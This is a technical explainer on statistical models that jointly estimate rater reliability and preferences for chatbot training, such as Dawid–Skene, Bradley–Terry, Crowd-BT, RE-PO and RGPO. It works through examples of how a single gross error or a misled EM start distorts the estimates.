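# How joint models of rater reliability and preferences respond to rare extreme errors

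## Learning preferences and rater reliability from the same labels

Developers teach chatbots what people like by collecting comparisons from raters, who are people or programs that label items or compare pairs. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like those picked. Raters differ in skill, attention and taste, and most questions have no answer key to check their labels against. A joint model is a statistical method that uses one set of labels to estimate both what people prefer and how reliable each rater is. It expresses reliability as a number or small table that shows how far to trust that rater's labels. The idea comes from the medical statistics of the 1970s. The method is weakest when a rater makes errors, or merely differs from other raters, in a way the model cannot represent.

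*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines MultiPref, a public collection of some 10,000 comparisons with four raters on each. In about 39% of the comparisons, raters picked opposite winners and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. In one of these, a user asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discussed style and other considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Nobody knows the right answer to the necklace question, and there may not be one.

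### From majority voting to estimated reliability

When raters disagree, the common approach is majority voting, which keeps the label that most raters gave and drops the rest. This takes little computation but loses information. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a 3–2 vote then enters training exactly as a 5–0 vote does. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, that majority voting also assumes raters are equally skilled and err independently. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, give the counterexample of one true expert among novices who share a mistake.

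A majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two novices are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right when all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), when the expert and exactly one novice are right (0.432), or when both novices are right and the expert is wrong (0.036). The total is 79.2%, compared with 90% for the expert alone.

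Weighting the votes fixes this. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule each vote for A from a rater of accuracy *p* multiplies the odds on A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. On a log scale, each vote adds or subtracts a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The expert's weight is 2.20 and a novice's is 0.41, so it takes six unanimous novices to overrule the expert. But computing the weights requires knowing each rater's accuracy, which nobody can work out without the right answers.

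Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in patient records, where clinicians' entries contain errors and the patient's true response is unavailable. In the Dawid–Skene model each rater *j* has a table of fixed error rates. Its entry *C*<sub>j</sub>(*t*, *k*) is the chance that the rater reports label *k* when the true label is *t*. For a comparison with the options "A", "B" and "tie" the table has nine entries. Given the tables, and the share π(*t*) of items whose true label is *t*, the labels on one item yield a probability for each possible truth:

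$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi(t)\prod_j C_j(t,\,k_j)$$

where *k*<sub>j</sub> is the label that rater *j* gave. An algorithm alternates between these probabilities and the tables until both settle.

The model relies on two assumptions, that raters err independently given an item's true label and that a rater's error rates are the same on every item. Raykar and colleagues, who applied the model to radiologists reading scans, conceded that neither is quite true, because some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion and almost all of them give the same label when a cancer is advanced.

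### Scores, reward models and DPO

The Dawid–Skene model does not account for how close a comparison is, and many comparisons of chatbot answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time, and were less consistent on choices they had first marked "slightly better". Raters who had a settled preference and reported it with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, would repeat their choices at the same rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Much of the disagreement could therefore occur without any bad raters.

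The standard way to allow for close calls is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each option has a score *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap, the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

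A rater prefers the better of two answers 73% of the time when their scores differ by 1 (for example, 2 and 1), and 99.3% of the time when they differ by 5.

Reliability can enter this formula in two ways. In a scaled model, it multiplies the gap, so rater *k* picks A with probability σ(γ<sub>k</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)). Doubling γ from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from 27% to 12% at a gap of 1, and from 0.7% to about 0.005% at a gap of 5. In a flip model, the rater forms a Bradley–Terry preference and then, with a fixed probability, reports the opposite. A rater who flips 5% of the time errs on about 5.6% of comparisons at a gap of 5, and the error rate stays above 5% however wide the gap becomes. A wrong answer from a good rater on an easy comparison is therefore nearly impossible under a scaled model but only uncommon under a flip model.

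Language-model training uses the same formula. A reward model is a network that scores an answer to a question. In the usual method, described by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that gives a single number. They then train the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In a second stage, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

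Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores an answer *y* as β log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)), where π(*y*) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to *y*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. Training on this loss makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the reference.

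Neither procedure, in its standard form, accounts for who gave each label, but some recent work does. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a flip model with DPO and three related losses, and reports win-rate gains of up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Huang and colleagues fit Dawid–Skene tables to MultiPref's 227 raters before running DPO. They found a mean reliability of 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and traced most scores below 0.4 to raters with too few labels for a stable estimate, so a low score may not mean that the rater is unreliable.

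The raters are often language models. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fit scaled models to panels of them. In one panel of eight, Xu and colleagues estimated scales from 0.046, which is close to random choice, to 3.511. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to such panels to find the items on which the panel's verdict is most likely to be wrong.

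### Raters judged by their own consensus

All these methods are circular. They estimate each rater's reliability by comparing their labels with the consensus, and they compute the consensus by weighting raters by reliability. Raykar and colleagues called this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Estimating both together gives an answer but adds no outside evidence.

If three raters label the same ten comparisons, two of them might agree on all ten while the third disagrees with them on four. A joint model that starts from the majority labels will settle on the pair's labels as the truth and estimate the raters' accuracies at 100%, 100% and 60%. But the thirty labels are equally consistent with the third rater being right every time, in which case the model has given 60% to a perfect rater and 100% to two raters who were right on only six of the ten comparisons.

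Independence between raters usually protects the method. Raters who work separately, and are right more often than not, agree mainly because they are right. This protection is weaker for comparisons than for labels with many categories, because with only two options, two raters who are both wrong always agree. Xu and colleagues state that their measure of reliability reflects how sharply a rater responds to the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness. In their model, choices alone can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse, because reversing every score and the sign of every reliability leaves all the predicted choices the same. They rule out the reversed solution by requiring reliabilities to be positive, which amounts to assuming that no rater is systematically backwards.

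The same caution applies to evidence that such models work. In a pool that Xu and colleagues built from six weaker and two stronger raters, weighting the raters raised the rank correlation with reference scores from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference scores came from the weighted model's own fit to the full data. Their comparison with the Chatbot Arena website's ranking is better evidence because that ranking is based on human votes from outside the panel. Weighting raised the correlation with it from 0.9699 to 0.9955, a small gain.

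### Three departures from the model

A good rater sometimes makes a gross error, which is a wrong answer on a comparison with a gap so large that almost any attentive rater would be right. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot names Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking for recent changes. A rater who knows that Zuma had left office but clicks on that answer has made a gross error. Cao and colleagues criticize standard training for giving an accidental misclick the same weight as a careful judgement. In a joint model, the misclick also counts as evidence about the rater, so it can affect how the model interprets all of that rater's other labels.

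A malicious rater gives wrong answers on purpose. A crude one reverses every answer. A cleverer one, hired to promote a product, might judge 95 of 100 comparisons honestly and lie on the five that include the product. Because most of the answers are honest, the model estimates that the rater is highly reliable and gives the dishonest answers high weight too.

The third departure arises when some raters belong to a subgroup with different preferences, rather than from error. A model with a single set of scores can only account for their differences by treating these raters as unreliable. In MultiPref, each pair has two labels from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them, about 265 pairs. Jha also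 sorted pairs by the difference in quality between the two chatbots. The groups' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs in the third with the smallest differences and 51.4% in the third with the largest. Under a scaled model, we would expect less disagreement as the difference grows, though the overall difference between two chatbots is only a rough guide to the gap between two particular answers. The experts also disagreed among themselves, as two experts on the same pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

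This departure may well be the most common. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of split comparisons by hand and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous question contributed to over 75% of disagreements. In the raw labels, however, a misclick, a lie and a minority preference all look the same, because each appears only as a rater disagreeing with the consensus. A misclick is a reason to discount one label and a lie is a reason to distrust the rater, but a minority preference is no reason to discount anyone.

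### How much bad data, and how much harm

Three measures from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, are useful here. One is the contamination rate, the share of labels or raters that do not follow the assumed model. The choice between counting labels and counting raters matters. MultiPref's 227 raters gave about 184 labels each on average. One rater who lies on every label contaminates 0.44% of the raters and, with an average workload, 0.44% of the labels. One misclick by every rater contaminates a similar share of the labels, 0.54%, but affects every rater's reliability estimate. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Given what Zhang and colleagues found about taste, it would be rash to treat all of these pairs as errors.

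The other two measures concern how the estimate responds to errors. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29 and their median, the middle value, is 6.28. If the fourth is mistyped as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65 but the median stays at 6.28. If it is mistyped as 631, the mean rises to 131.23 and the median is still 6.28.

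The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong or useless. For the mean it is one value in *n* (here one in five), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For the median it is about one half. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate moves when a tiny amount of a given kind of data is added. If a small share ε of the data sits at the value *x*, the mean moves from μ to (1 − ε)μ + ε*x*, a shift of ε(*x* − μ). The mean's influence function is therefore *x* − μ, which grows without limit as *x* does. The median's influence function is bounded, so beyond a certain point, making *x* more extreme does not move the median any further.

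The mistyped length also shows how an extreme error can escape detection. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but 63.1 lies only 1.79 away because it pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. Statisticians call this effect masking. Measured from the median, in units of a median-based spread, the same value's distance is 1,277.5. In joint models, the suspect labels help set the standard used to assess them, which makes the models both circular and vulnerable to masking.

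Unlike a mistyped length, a wrong preference label has no numerical size of its own. It is extreme only if the gap between the two answers is large, and the model has to estimate that gap.

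## How the joint estimate is computed

The Dawid–Skene model uses an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM). EM starts with a guess about either the right answers or the raters' reliabilities, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between the two until the estimates stop changing.

### EM with two labels

Suppose each comparison has two options, A and B, and no ties. The Dawid–Skene table for rater *j* then reduces to two accuracies: *a*<sub>j</sub>, the chance of choosing A when A is right, and *b*<sub>j</sub>, the chance of choosing B when B is right. These can differ, for example if a rater tends to click whichever answer comes first. Let π be the share of comparisons on which A is right.

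The expectation step takes the current accuracies as given and computes the probability μ<sub>i</sub> that A is right on comparison *i*:

$$\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} \;=\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \;+ \sum_{j\ \text{chose A}}\log\frac{a_j}{1-b_j} \;- \sum_{j\ \text{chose B}}\log\frac{b_j}{1-a_j}$$

Each vote contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if it is right to its probability if it is wrong. For a rater who is equally accurate on both kinds of comparison (*a*<sub>j</sub> = *b*<sub>j</sub> = *p*), this is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the weight from Bayes' rule.

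Suppose a rater with accuracy 0.9 chooses A, two raters with accuracy 0.6 choose B, and π is one half. The first vote multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the other two divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds come to 9/2.25 = 4, so the posterior probability of A is 0.8, although a majority vote would have picked B.

When a rater's two accuracies differ, their votes for A and for B carry different weights. For example, a rater might choose A on 95% of the comparisons where A is right, but B on only 60% of those where B is right. Their vote for A then has a weight of log(0.95/0.40) = 0.87, and their vote for B has a weight of log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. The vote for B counts for more because this rater seldom chooses B by mistake.

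The maximization step takes the probabilities μ<sub>i</sub> as given and re-estimates the raters:

$$a_j=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\ \text{chose A}}\mu_i}{\sum_{i:\,j\ \text{voted}}\mu_i},\qquad b_j=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j\ \text{chose B}}(1-\mu_i)}{\sum_{i:\,j\ \text{voted}}(1-\mu_i)}$$

The new π is the average of the μ<sub>i</sub>. These updates are ordinary success rates with fractional counts. In the example above, the rater who chose A counts as 0.8 correct and 0.2 wrong, and each of the other two counts as 0.2 correct and 0.8 wrong.

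No round of EM can make the observed labels less probable under the model, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". Ibrahim and colleagues note that the work per round grows only in proportion to the numbers of items and raters. They also warn that EM guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, so different starting guesses can lead to different answers. Some alternatives avoid EM's alternating steps. One estimates the labels from the leading eigenvector of a table of how often raters gave any two items the same label, but its original form requires every rater to label every item.

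### Errors on easy and hard pairs

The flip and scaled models add the gap between the options, which the Dawid–Skene model ignores. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a flip model called Crowd-BT. If *q*<sub>k</sub> is the chance that rater *k* reports the preference they formed and does not reverse it, then

$$P(k \text{ chooses A over B}) = q_k\,\sigma(s_A-s_B) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(s_B-s_A)$$

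On a near-tie, every rater is right about half the time, whatever their *q*. On easy pairs, the error rate levels off at 1 − *q*, as one would expect from misclicks or lapses of attention.

The scaled model comes from a different account of why raters err. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a rater perceives each option's score with some random noise and picks the option that seems better. A more reliable rater has less noise. This noise is the only source of error, so the account does not include slips of the hand. With a suitable noise distribution, it gives the scaled model's formula, σ(γ<sub>k</sub>(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)). Noise of a given size rarely reverses a large gap between scores, so the error rate falls roughly as *e*<sup>−γ<sub>k</sub> × gap</sup>.

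The two models can predict similar error rates for a rater on moderately hard pairs but different rates on easy ones. For example, if a rater is right 80% of the time at a gap of 2, the scaled model fits this with γ = 0.693 and the flip model with *q* = 0.894. At a gap of 6, the scaled model predicts an error rate of 1.5% and the flip model predicts 10.8%. At a gap of 10, the predictions are 0.1% and 10.6%.

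Overall ranking accuracy is weak evidence of whether the scaled model or the flip model is right. Jin and colleagues simulated three accurate and six poor raters comparing 20 items, with choices generated from a scaled model. In the setting with the sharpest contrast between raters and the most data, the scaled model's ranking had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.964 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The flip model reached 0.962 although its assumption was wrong, and a Bradley–Terry model that ignored reliability reached 0.879.

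Real data show a similar pattern. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces is older. The scaled model of Jin and colleagues ordered 79.20% of pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 79.17% and plain Bradley–Terry 79.01%. On a smaller set of judgements about which of two passages is harder to read, Crowd-BT scored 70.02% and the scaled model 69.53%. The face data could hardly have separated these two models, because the people who collected the data had already removed raters who did badly on test pairs with large age gaps, and errors on such pairs are the ones the two models treat differently.

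In both models, a search can miss the highest point of the likelihood, so the starting point matters here too. Chen and colleagues start with *q* = 1 for every rater, then alternate between fitting scores and fitting reliabilities. They suggest testing raters on a few comparisons with known answers only if spammers and malicious raters are so common that the average rater is no better than random. Shejole and colleagues write that Crowd-BT requires such test questions, which overstates the original advice.

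### A faster algorithm for the scaled model

Because of the logistic function σ, neither the scores nor the reliabilities in the scaled model have a closed-form solution. Jin and colleagues take many small steps along the slope of the likelihood, first for one set and then for the other. Shejole and colleagues use an identity from Bayesian statistics to replace these steps with exact updates.

For comparison *i*, let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the score of the option the rater chose minus the score of the other, so that *d*<sub>i</sub> is negative when the rater chose the lower-scored option. Write η<sub>i</sub> for γ*d*<sub>i</sub>. The identity is

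$$\sigma(\eta_i)=\tfrac12\,e^{\eta_i/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\eta_i^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega$$

where *p*(ω) is the density of a Pólya-Gamma variable, a positive random quantity that statisticians devised for this purpose. If we knew ω, the logarithm of each comparison's probability would be a quadratic in η<sub>i</sub>, and quadratics are easy to maximize. Nobody observes ω, so the algorithm treats it as hidden data, in the place that the true label occupies in Dawid–Skene. The expectation step replaces it with its average given the current estimates:

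$$\kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\eta_i}$$

This equals 1/4 when η<sub>i</sub> is zero and shrinks as η<sub>i</sub> moves away from zero in either direction.

With the κ<sub>i</sub> and the scores held fixed, the best reliability for a rater (β in the notation of Shejole and colleagues) is

$$\gamma=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where the sums run over that rater's comparisons. Right answers add their gap to the numerator and wrong answers subtract theirs, so a mistake on an easy pair costs more than a mistake on a close one. In practice the algorithm also adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls the estimates for raters with few labels towards zero.

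For a rater who judged ten pairs, each with a gap of 2, and got eight right, the numerator is 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12. If γ starts at 1, every κ is 0.190, the denominator is 15.2 and the new γ is 0.79. Repeating the calculation gives 0.72 and then 0.70. Further repetitions converge to 0.693, the value at which the model predicts eight right answers in ten.

The scores come from a set of linear equations, one per item. For item *j*,

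$$\sum_{i\ \text{involving}\ j}\gamma_{(i)}^2\,\kappa_i\,\big(s_j-s_{\text{opponent}}\big)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{\text{wins}}\gamma_{(i)}-\sum_{\text{losses}}\gamma_{(i)}\Big)$$

where γ<sub>(i)</sub> is the reliability of the rater who made comparison *i*. The right side is the item's record of wins and losses, with each result weighted by the rater's reliability. The left side adjusts for the strength of the opponents. If chains of comparisons link all the items and the scores must average zero, the equations have exactly one solution.

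The algorithm's advantage is mainly speed. On the face data it finished in 6.6 seconds, compared with 83 for Jin and colleagues' method and 138 for Crowd-BT, and its accuracy of 79.21% was almost the same as theirs. Reliability weighting mattered more when Shejole and colleagues added spammers to the data.

Their convergence theory shows that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next and that the estimates approach a stationary point, where the slope of the likelihood is zero in every direction. It also bounds how far the solution of each maximization step can be from the best solution for that step. Neither result shows how close the estimates are to the true scores or the raters' true reliabilities. A stationary point need not be the most probable solution, and even the most probable solution can be wrong if the scaled model misdescribes how raters err.

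The bound on the maximization step also has conditions that real data do not meet. Scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and reliabilities cannot exceed 1. Under those limits, the most reliable rater would pick the better item only 55% of the time, even on the easiest pair. The number of comparisons must also be at least a constant multiple of the number of raters times the number of items. For the face data, that product is 37.4 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons.

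The proof also assumes that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. A rater who never repeats a pair must then make fewer comparisons than there are items, so without repeats the total is less than the number of raters times the number of items. But the proof's inequalities imply that the total must be millions of times that product. These conditions contradict each other unless raters repeat pairs, so the bound does not explain the algorithm's performance, which may still be good.

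Jin and colleagues prove that if their method starts close enough to the true scores and reliabilities, its estimates approach them at a steady rate, up to an error that shrinks as the data grow. In practice they start every rater at γ = 1, assuming that most raters are trustworthy, but nothing ensures that this is close enough.

### Reliability in language-model training

A ranking has one score per item, but a language model must learn to judge answers that no rater has seen. RE-PO handles this by putting the language model where the scores would be in a flip model. Let *p* be the probability that the model in training gives to the rater's recorded choice, computed from the DPO formula. The expectation step gives the probability that the label is correct:

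$$w=\frac{p\,q_k}{p\,q_k+(1-p)(1-q_k)}$$

Training then uses the recorded choice with weight *w* and the opposite choice with weight 1 − *w*. After every batch, each rater's *q*<sub>k</sub> moves towards the average *w* of their labels. For a rater with *q*<sub>k</sub> = 0.9, the weight is 0.90 if the language model gives the recorded choice a probability of *p* = 0.5, 0.99 if *p* = 0.95 and 0.32 if *p* = 0.05.

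When *q* is above 0.5, a low weight weakens training towards the recorded choice but does not reverse it. The push on the gap between the two answers is proportional to *w* − *p*, and *w* is still larger than *p*. At *p* = 0.05 the push is 0.27, compared with 0.95 under standard DPO. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that a low weight turns training towards the opposite answer.

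In one example where RE-PO works as intended, a prompt asked for the topic of a text about a South Korean film, as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both answers began with the right number. The answer labeled the winner then added a long series of further, unrequested problems and solutions, while the loser added only a short explanation. RE-PO put the probability that this label was correct at about 0.037.

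The largest reported gains come from the main experiments, where the training data did not identify raters, so they do not show that it helps to know who gave each label. Cao and colleagues treated every label as coming from one virtual rater. With a single *q* for the whole dataset, all the variation in *w* comes from the language model's own predictions. In this setup, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. This result also depends on the starting value of *q*. The main experiments used 0.9, the best of four values on that benchmark, and the other three gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%.

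The experiment on MultiPref is more relevant because it estimated a separate *q* for each rater. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. Because the baseline was standard DPO, the comparison does not separate the benefit of estimating *q* separately for each rater from the benefit of discounting labels that are implausible under the model.

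Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), Huang and colleagues' method, finishes the Dawid–Skene fit before DPO begins, so the language model never affects the reliability estimates. RGPO takes the most probable label for each comparison, drops the ties, and multiplies the DPO loss on each remaining pair by a weight that depends on how much the raters agreed.

To compute the weight, RGPO adds up the reliabilities of the raters on each side, ignoring votes for a tie. It converts the two sides' shares of the total into an agreement score *s*, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The weight is ½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant. Since *s* is never negative, the weight never falls below one half. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 vote gets 0.88, so the closely split comparison still counts more than half as much as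 the unanimous one.

This agreement score does not follow Bayes' rule, so RGPO uses one rule to choose the label and another to decide how much to trust it. If a rater with reliability 0.9 disagrees with two raters with reliability 0.6, the single rater has 0.9/2.1 = 43% of the total reliability, and RGPO treats the comparison as almost evenly split. In the two-label calculation, the same votes made the single rater's answer 80% probable.

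On MultiPref, RGPO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate for Llama-3-8B from 35.55% to 38.30%. Most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene labels, since the win rate was still 37.48% without the agreement weights but only 35.77% without the reliability estimates. For Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, RGPO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate by about one point but lowered its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

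The Dawid–Skene step also changes which comparisons the model is trained on. It classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, which cut the training set from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. Some of the improvement may come from dropping disputed pairs. To test this, Huang and colleagues removed the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence. DPO then reached only 36.08%, so that kind of filtering explains little of the gain.

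RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its raters. Using each label's position in the record (first, second and so on) in place of the rater's identity, RGPO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate for Llama-3-8B from 28.78% to 31.82%. As with RE-PO's virtual rater, the method helped without the raters' identities, which its reliability estimates should depend on.

### How an early mistake about a rater grows

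Each step of EM uses the other's output, so a small error in a starting guess can grow. Suppose four raters judge the same ten comparisons. All four agree on six. On the other four comparisons, Ana and Ben choose one answer and Carl and Dee choose the other. Carl and Dee are right on all ten.

The labels alone are symmetrical between the two pairs of raters. In this example, each rater has a single accuracy for both labels, starting at 0.70 for Ana, Ben and Dee and at 0.60 for Carl, perhaps because of a mistake on an earlier task. On a disputed comparison, Ben's and Dee's votes cancel out. Ana's vote carries odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and Carl's 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds favour the wrong answer by 1.56 to 1, a probability of 0.61.

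The maximization step then credits Ana and Ben with 0.61 of a correct answer on each disputed comparison, and Carl and Dee with 0.39. Each rater gets 0.95 on each of the six agreed comparisons. The new accuracy estimates are 0.81 for Ana and Ben and 0.73 for Carl and Dee. Dee's estimate started equal to Ana's and Ben's and is now lower only because she agrees with Carl.

In the second round, both Ana and Ben outweigh their opponents. The odds on the wrong answer rise to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73, which again widens the difference in accuracy.

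| Round | Probability of the wrong answer on disputed comparisons | Accuracy of Ana and Ben | Accuracy of Carl and Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.60 |

By the fourth round, the model assigns four wrong answers a probability close to 1 and estimates the reliability of two perfect raters at 60%. If Ana had started at 0.60 instead of Carl, the same arithmetic would have led to the right answers with equal confidence. This dependence on a small initial difference cannot be seen from the final numbers.

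More raters make this less likely. A fifth rater who starts at 0.70 and sides with Carl and Dee on the disputed comparisons would shift the first-round odds to 1.5 to 1 in their favour, and the loop would then amplify the right answers.

The estimate can also go wrong from a good starting guess. Without Dee, this becomes the earlier example of three raters and ten comparisons, in which a model that started from the majority labels rated a perfect rater at 60%. If the model instead starts with Carl's accuracy at 0.9 and the other two raters' at 0.6, which is close to the truth, the probability that Carl's answer to a disputed comparison is correct is 0.80 in the first round, as calculated earlier. It then falls to 0.70, 0.53 and 0.26 in the next three rounds. The model assumes that raters err independently, in which case two raters who are right only 60% of the time would be unlikely to agree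 on all ten comparisons. Their agreement therefore raises the model's estimates of their accuracy, even though they make the same mistakes.

Published tests of starting values cover only part of this problem. Shejole and colleagues found that accuracy on the face data changed little across a wide range of starting reliabilities. But they gave every rater the same starting value, so they did not test what happens when one good rater starts with a lower value than the others.

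RE-PO uses the language model's preferences to help estimate which labels are correct, and those labels then shape the model's preferences. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, provided the model's preferences already match the true ones. This assumption removes the circularity, because the preferences used to judge the raters no longer depend on their labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels, but they did not see this in their experiments, which started from models already trained to follow instructions.

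## What one gross error does to a good rater's estimated reliability

How much one misclick lowers a good rater's estimated reliability depends on how the model accounts for mistakes. In a scaled model, the drop grows with the gap between the options. In a flip model, it soon levels off as the gap grows, and in the Dawid–Skene model it does not depend on the gap. The arithmetic is simplest if we hold the item scores fixed, as though many other raters had already determined them.

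### A penalty that grows with the gap

In the scaled model, the log-likelihood of one rater's choices is the sum of log σ(γ*d*<sub>i</sub>), where *d*<sub>i</sub> is again the score of the chosen option minus the score of the other. Setting its slope in γ to zero gives

$$\sum_{\text{right}} g_i\,\sigma(-\gamma g_i)\;=\;\sum_{\text{wrong}} g_i\,\sigma(\gamma g_i)$$

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the size of the gap. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, derive the same condition for a system that trains simulated robots on comparisons from several raters. The left side is the credit a rater earns from right answers, and the right side is the debit from wrong ones. A right answer on an easy pair earns almost no credit, because it was nearly certain anyway, but a wrong answer costs almost the whole gap. At γ = 1 and a gap of 10, the credit is 0.0005 and the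 debit is 10.

Take a rater who judges 100 comparisons at a gap of 2 and gets 88 right. The condition reduces to σ(2γ) = 0.88, so γ is 1.00. If the rater then gets one more comparison wrong, at a gap of *D*, the condition becomes

$$176 = 200\,\sigma(2\gamma) + D\,\sigma(\gamma D)$$

An error at *D* = 2 lowers γ to 0.96. An error at *D* = 10 lowers it to 0.79, as much as six extra errors at *D* = 2 would.

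For a small change, the fall in γ is approximately

$$\frac{D\,\sigma(\gamma D)}{\sum_i g_i^2\,\sigma(\gamma g_i)\,\big(1-\sigma(\gamma g_i)\big)}$$

The denominator, 42.2 here, measures how tightly the existing labels constrain γ. When the gap *D* is large, σ(γ*D*) is close to 1, so the drop in estimated γ is roughly proportional to *D*. At a gap of 10, the formula gives a drop of 0.24, slightly more than the exact 0.20.

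| Added error | γ in the scaled model | *q* in the flip model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap of 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gap of 5 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gap of 10 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Gap of 20 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

These figures come from the two formulas, not from experiments. In a full joint fit, the wrong label would also narrow the estimated gap, which would reduce the penalty, especially for items with few labels.

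The lower γ describes the rater badly at both gaps. It predicts mistakes on 17% of the comparisons at a gap of 2, where the rater made 12%, and still gives the gross error a chance of only about 1 in 2,800. The rater can't easily raise γ again, either. If they also judge 100 pairs at a gap of 10 and get every one right, γ rises only from 0.79 to 0.80. After 1,000 such answers, it is still only 0.84.

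An error at five times the usual gap is an extreme case. If item scores follow a bell curve and the pairs are random, the gap exceeds three times its root-mean-square value in about one comparison in 370, and five times that value in only one in 1.7 million. An error at three times the usual gap, or a gap of 6 in this example, lowers γ to 0.87. Comparisons of chatbot answers may include more extreme gaps, since a good answer is sometimes paired with gibberish.

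Statisticians know this shrinkage from logistic regression, which fits the probability of a yes-or-no outcome with the same σ curve. Estimating γ with the scores fixed is a logistic regression with the gap as its only explanatory variable. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that adding outliers can shrink the slopes of such a regression to zero, but can't send them to infinity if the original data had a finite solution. With *k* explanatory variables and an intercept, 2*k* badly placed points are enough to shrink the slopes to zero.

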